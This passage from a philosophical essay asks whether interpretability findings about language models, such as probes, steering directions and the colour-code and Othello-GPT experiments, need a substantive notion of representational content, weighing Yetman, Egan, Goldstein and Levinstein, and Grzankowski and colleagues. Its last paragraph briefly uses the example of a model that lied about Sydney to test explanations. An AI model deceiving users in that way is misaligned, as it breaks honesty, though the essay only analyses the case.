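The two networks are therefore perfectly aligned, but the original matches the verb to the subject and is always right, while the variant matches it to the nearest noun and is wrong in 10% of sentences. So alignment does not show which information a network uses, let alone what its internal states represent.

The measured result already concerns covariation between models, so it needs no restatement. Landau and Keren also describe a weaker reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the statistical structure behind their data. This can be stated as a causal claim that regularities in the world shape both photographs and captions, and so push models towards similar internal structures. Researchers could test this claim against rival explanations, such as overlapping training data. But Huh and colleagues invite a stronger reading when they compare their hypothesis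 to the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. The claim that models represent the structure of reality in this sense does need the substantial notion. Landau and Keren say that to support it, researchers would have to identify the states that carry the content and show how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks.

### Could a look-up table do as well?

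Yetman argues that nobody can explain some of what language models do without supposing that they have representations. On Yetman's account, an internal state *R* of a system represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions:

1. Information: *R* carries information about *z*.
2. Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
3. Behaviour: exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to *z*, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
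4. Role: *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman says these conditions are enough for representation, but stays neutral on whether they are all necessary. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, which its owner can use to get around. It also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but the owner does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map does not represent the ink.

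Yetman's account differs from Harding's in at least three ways. Harding's criteria cover only properties, while Yetman's conditions also cover objects, propositions and other features. Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants the same representation to help explain behavior across tasks, as one map helps explain every journey its owner makes. Yetman also drops Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of being wrong. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain failure, but someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably fail, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them.

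Yetman considers the look-up table the main rival to representation. A look-up table is a stored list that pairs each input with an output, and some critics describe language models in roughly this way, as machines that stitch together sequences from their training text. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but some models can handle inputs that no stored list could cover. For example, Othello-GPT still made legal moves after researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data.

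Yetman's other example is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed a language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names and then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. The model might have memorised the standard codes, so the researchers also rotated the colours, giving every name a new code but keeping the relations between colours the same. It then scored 36%. When they assigned the codes at random, which destroyed those relations, it scored 13%.

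A critic could reply that a model might use a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. Suppose a translation program stores pairs of letters from "kitten" next to the French word "chaton". Given the unfamiliar word "kitty", it finds that "ki", "it" and "tt" match and answers "chaton" again. Yetman answers that these stored groups themselves represent features of the input. This may be right, but then the argument rules out only exact memorisation, and any system that responds to shared features of its inputs can count as having representations.

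Good performance doesn't prove that a system has a representation, as Yetman recognises. A driver may reach a school from a new starting point by using a map, trying every road, or always turning right. Nor does failure prove that a system lacks one, since a driver with a perfect map could find all the roads closed. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model, using probes to test the first two conditions and interventions to test the last two.

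A restatement can therefore capture all four conditions, which concern the information in a state, the system's ability to use it, and its effects across a range of circumstances. The conditions also leave content partly open. In the toy network, they probably rule out that *h*1 represents the nearest noun, because the verb doesn't agree with that noun when the two nouns differ in number. But *h*1 meets them for both the number of the subject and the number of the upcoming verb. Yetman explicitly leaves open how the contents of a language model's states are determined. The argument supports a demanding notion of use, and it would succeed even if Egan were right that content is only a gloss.

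### Does content unify explanations?

Yetman also argues that representations allow more general explanations of behavior. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points, despite many obstacles. A biologist who described only nerves and muscles would need a different explanation for every route. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is and has the goal of reaching it, one explanation covers all the routes.

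Neural networks offer similar cases. Schiffman's six language models differ in size and weights, but in each of them a single direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An explanation that listed weights would need a new list for each model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability research in general as peculiar because researchers know every number in a network and can change any of them exactly, yet often don't understand what the network is doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that understanding requires a kind of compression, a short description that uses regularities to let people predict new cases.

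These are good reasons not to explain networks weight by weight, but a restatement doesn't explain them that way. "A direction in each model sets the number of the verb" is short, covers all six models and lets us predict what will happen when someone reverses the direction. Similarly, a biologist could say that some state in the squirrel's brain varies with the position of the feeder and steers the squirrel's movements accordingly, whatever route it takes. The different routes share the same relation between the state, the feeder and the behaviour, and we can describe that relation without adding that the state has content.

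Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the substantial notion more directly. They argue that the activations of language models can refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They take five conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet every one:

- The activations carry information about the world.
- They affect the output.
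- They support recognisable patterns of reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They result from a process of selection, in this case training.

They are less sure whether the models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence on such dispositions inconclusive.

If these theories are roughly right, the argument gives some reason to think that activations have contents. It gives less reason to think that each activation has one definite content, because the theories can assign different contents to the same state. It also doesn't show that any experiment depends on these contents. Goldstein and Levinstein use the experimental results to argue that the theories' conditions are met, so the results have to be established without relying on the conclusion about content.

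### Can a restatement debunk content?

A general reason to expect restatements to work is that no probe or intervention could distinguish a trained model from the accidental copy whose weights came from a random number generator. On a strictly historical theory of content, the copy's activations have no content at first, yet the results can still be true of it. If content instead depends on a state's present causes, effects and relations, the copy's states have the same contents as the original's, but a full enough restatement could include everything that gives them those contents. In both cases, results from these methods can be true and yield their predictions without mentioning content.

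It does not follow that activations have no content. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine similar arguments against the idea that language models have minds. Critics sometimes say that beliefs are not needed to explain what a model writes, because the model is only multiplying matrices or predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument also requires that the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the explanation without beliefs is the better one.

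Explanations at different levels often don't compete. People usually accept that a person reached for a glass both because they were thirsty and because certain neurons fired. Similarly, a model might predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning, since predicting that word is a problem in logic.

The explanation without beliefs is usually simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simplicity makes it better only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. For example, in the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. If the model passes because it can work out what other people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability. We can't predict this from the fact that the model multiplies matrices, which is equally compatible with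 passing and failing.

Grzankowski and colleagues call their position modest inflationism. They think it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as these words don't imply too much, but they urge more caution about consciousness.

Their first reply also defends content against the restatement test. The content of *h*1 might depend entirely on its causes, effects and history, as the pressure of a gas depends entirely on its molecules. Gases have pressure even if physicists can in principle describe them without mentioning it. Someone who thinks that states really have contents can therefore accept every restatement and still believe that content is part of a good explanation.

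Their second reply has less force here, because a restatement is much more informative than "it multiplies matrices". Suppose researchers found a state that tracked where each character in a story had last seen an object, and that the model's answers followed this state. They could predict success on many other stories like the one about Sally, and how the answers would change if they altered the state. Egan can cite explanations like this one when she says that vehicles, covariation and the computation itself provide the explanation.

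The best case for content is one where different systems track the same thing imperfectly. Suppose two networks track whether a subject is singular or plural. One relies on noun endings and fails on "mice", while the other relies on word order and fails on questions. Their internal states covary with different things, and each matches the subject's number only most of the time. If both states represent that number, the networks succeed for the same reason, and both kinds of failure are errors. A list of what each state covaries with would include the failures only as further facts about when the state is active.

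A critic can answer that both states survived training because they usually matched the subject. This explains what the networks have in common and gives a sense in which the failures are failures. But the two sides now agree on all the facts. A defender of teleosemantics will say that this history gives the states their content. Egan can accept the history but deny that it picks out one content, because she thinks theorists choose among the ways a state fits the world according to what they want to explain.

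The only remaining sense in which a result might need the substantial notion is explanatory, and that need is most plausible when people already describe the behaviour in terms of content. Someone who asks why a model lied about Sydney has assumed that it took the sentence to be false. Under the restatement, the explanation is that a state which is normally low on false sentences was low on this one, and the model wrote the sentence because of that state. If the model really lied, this explanation may leave something out. But the same measurements would fit a model that only behaved like a liar, so we can't use them to establish that there was a lie to explain.
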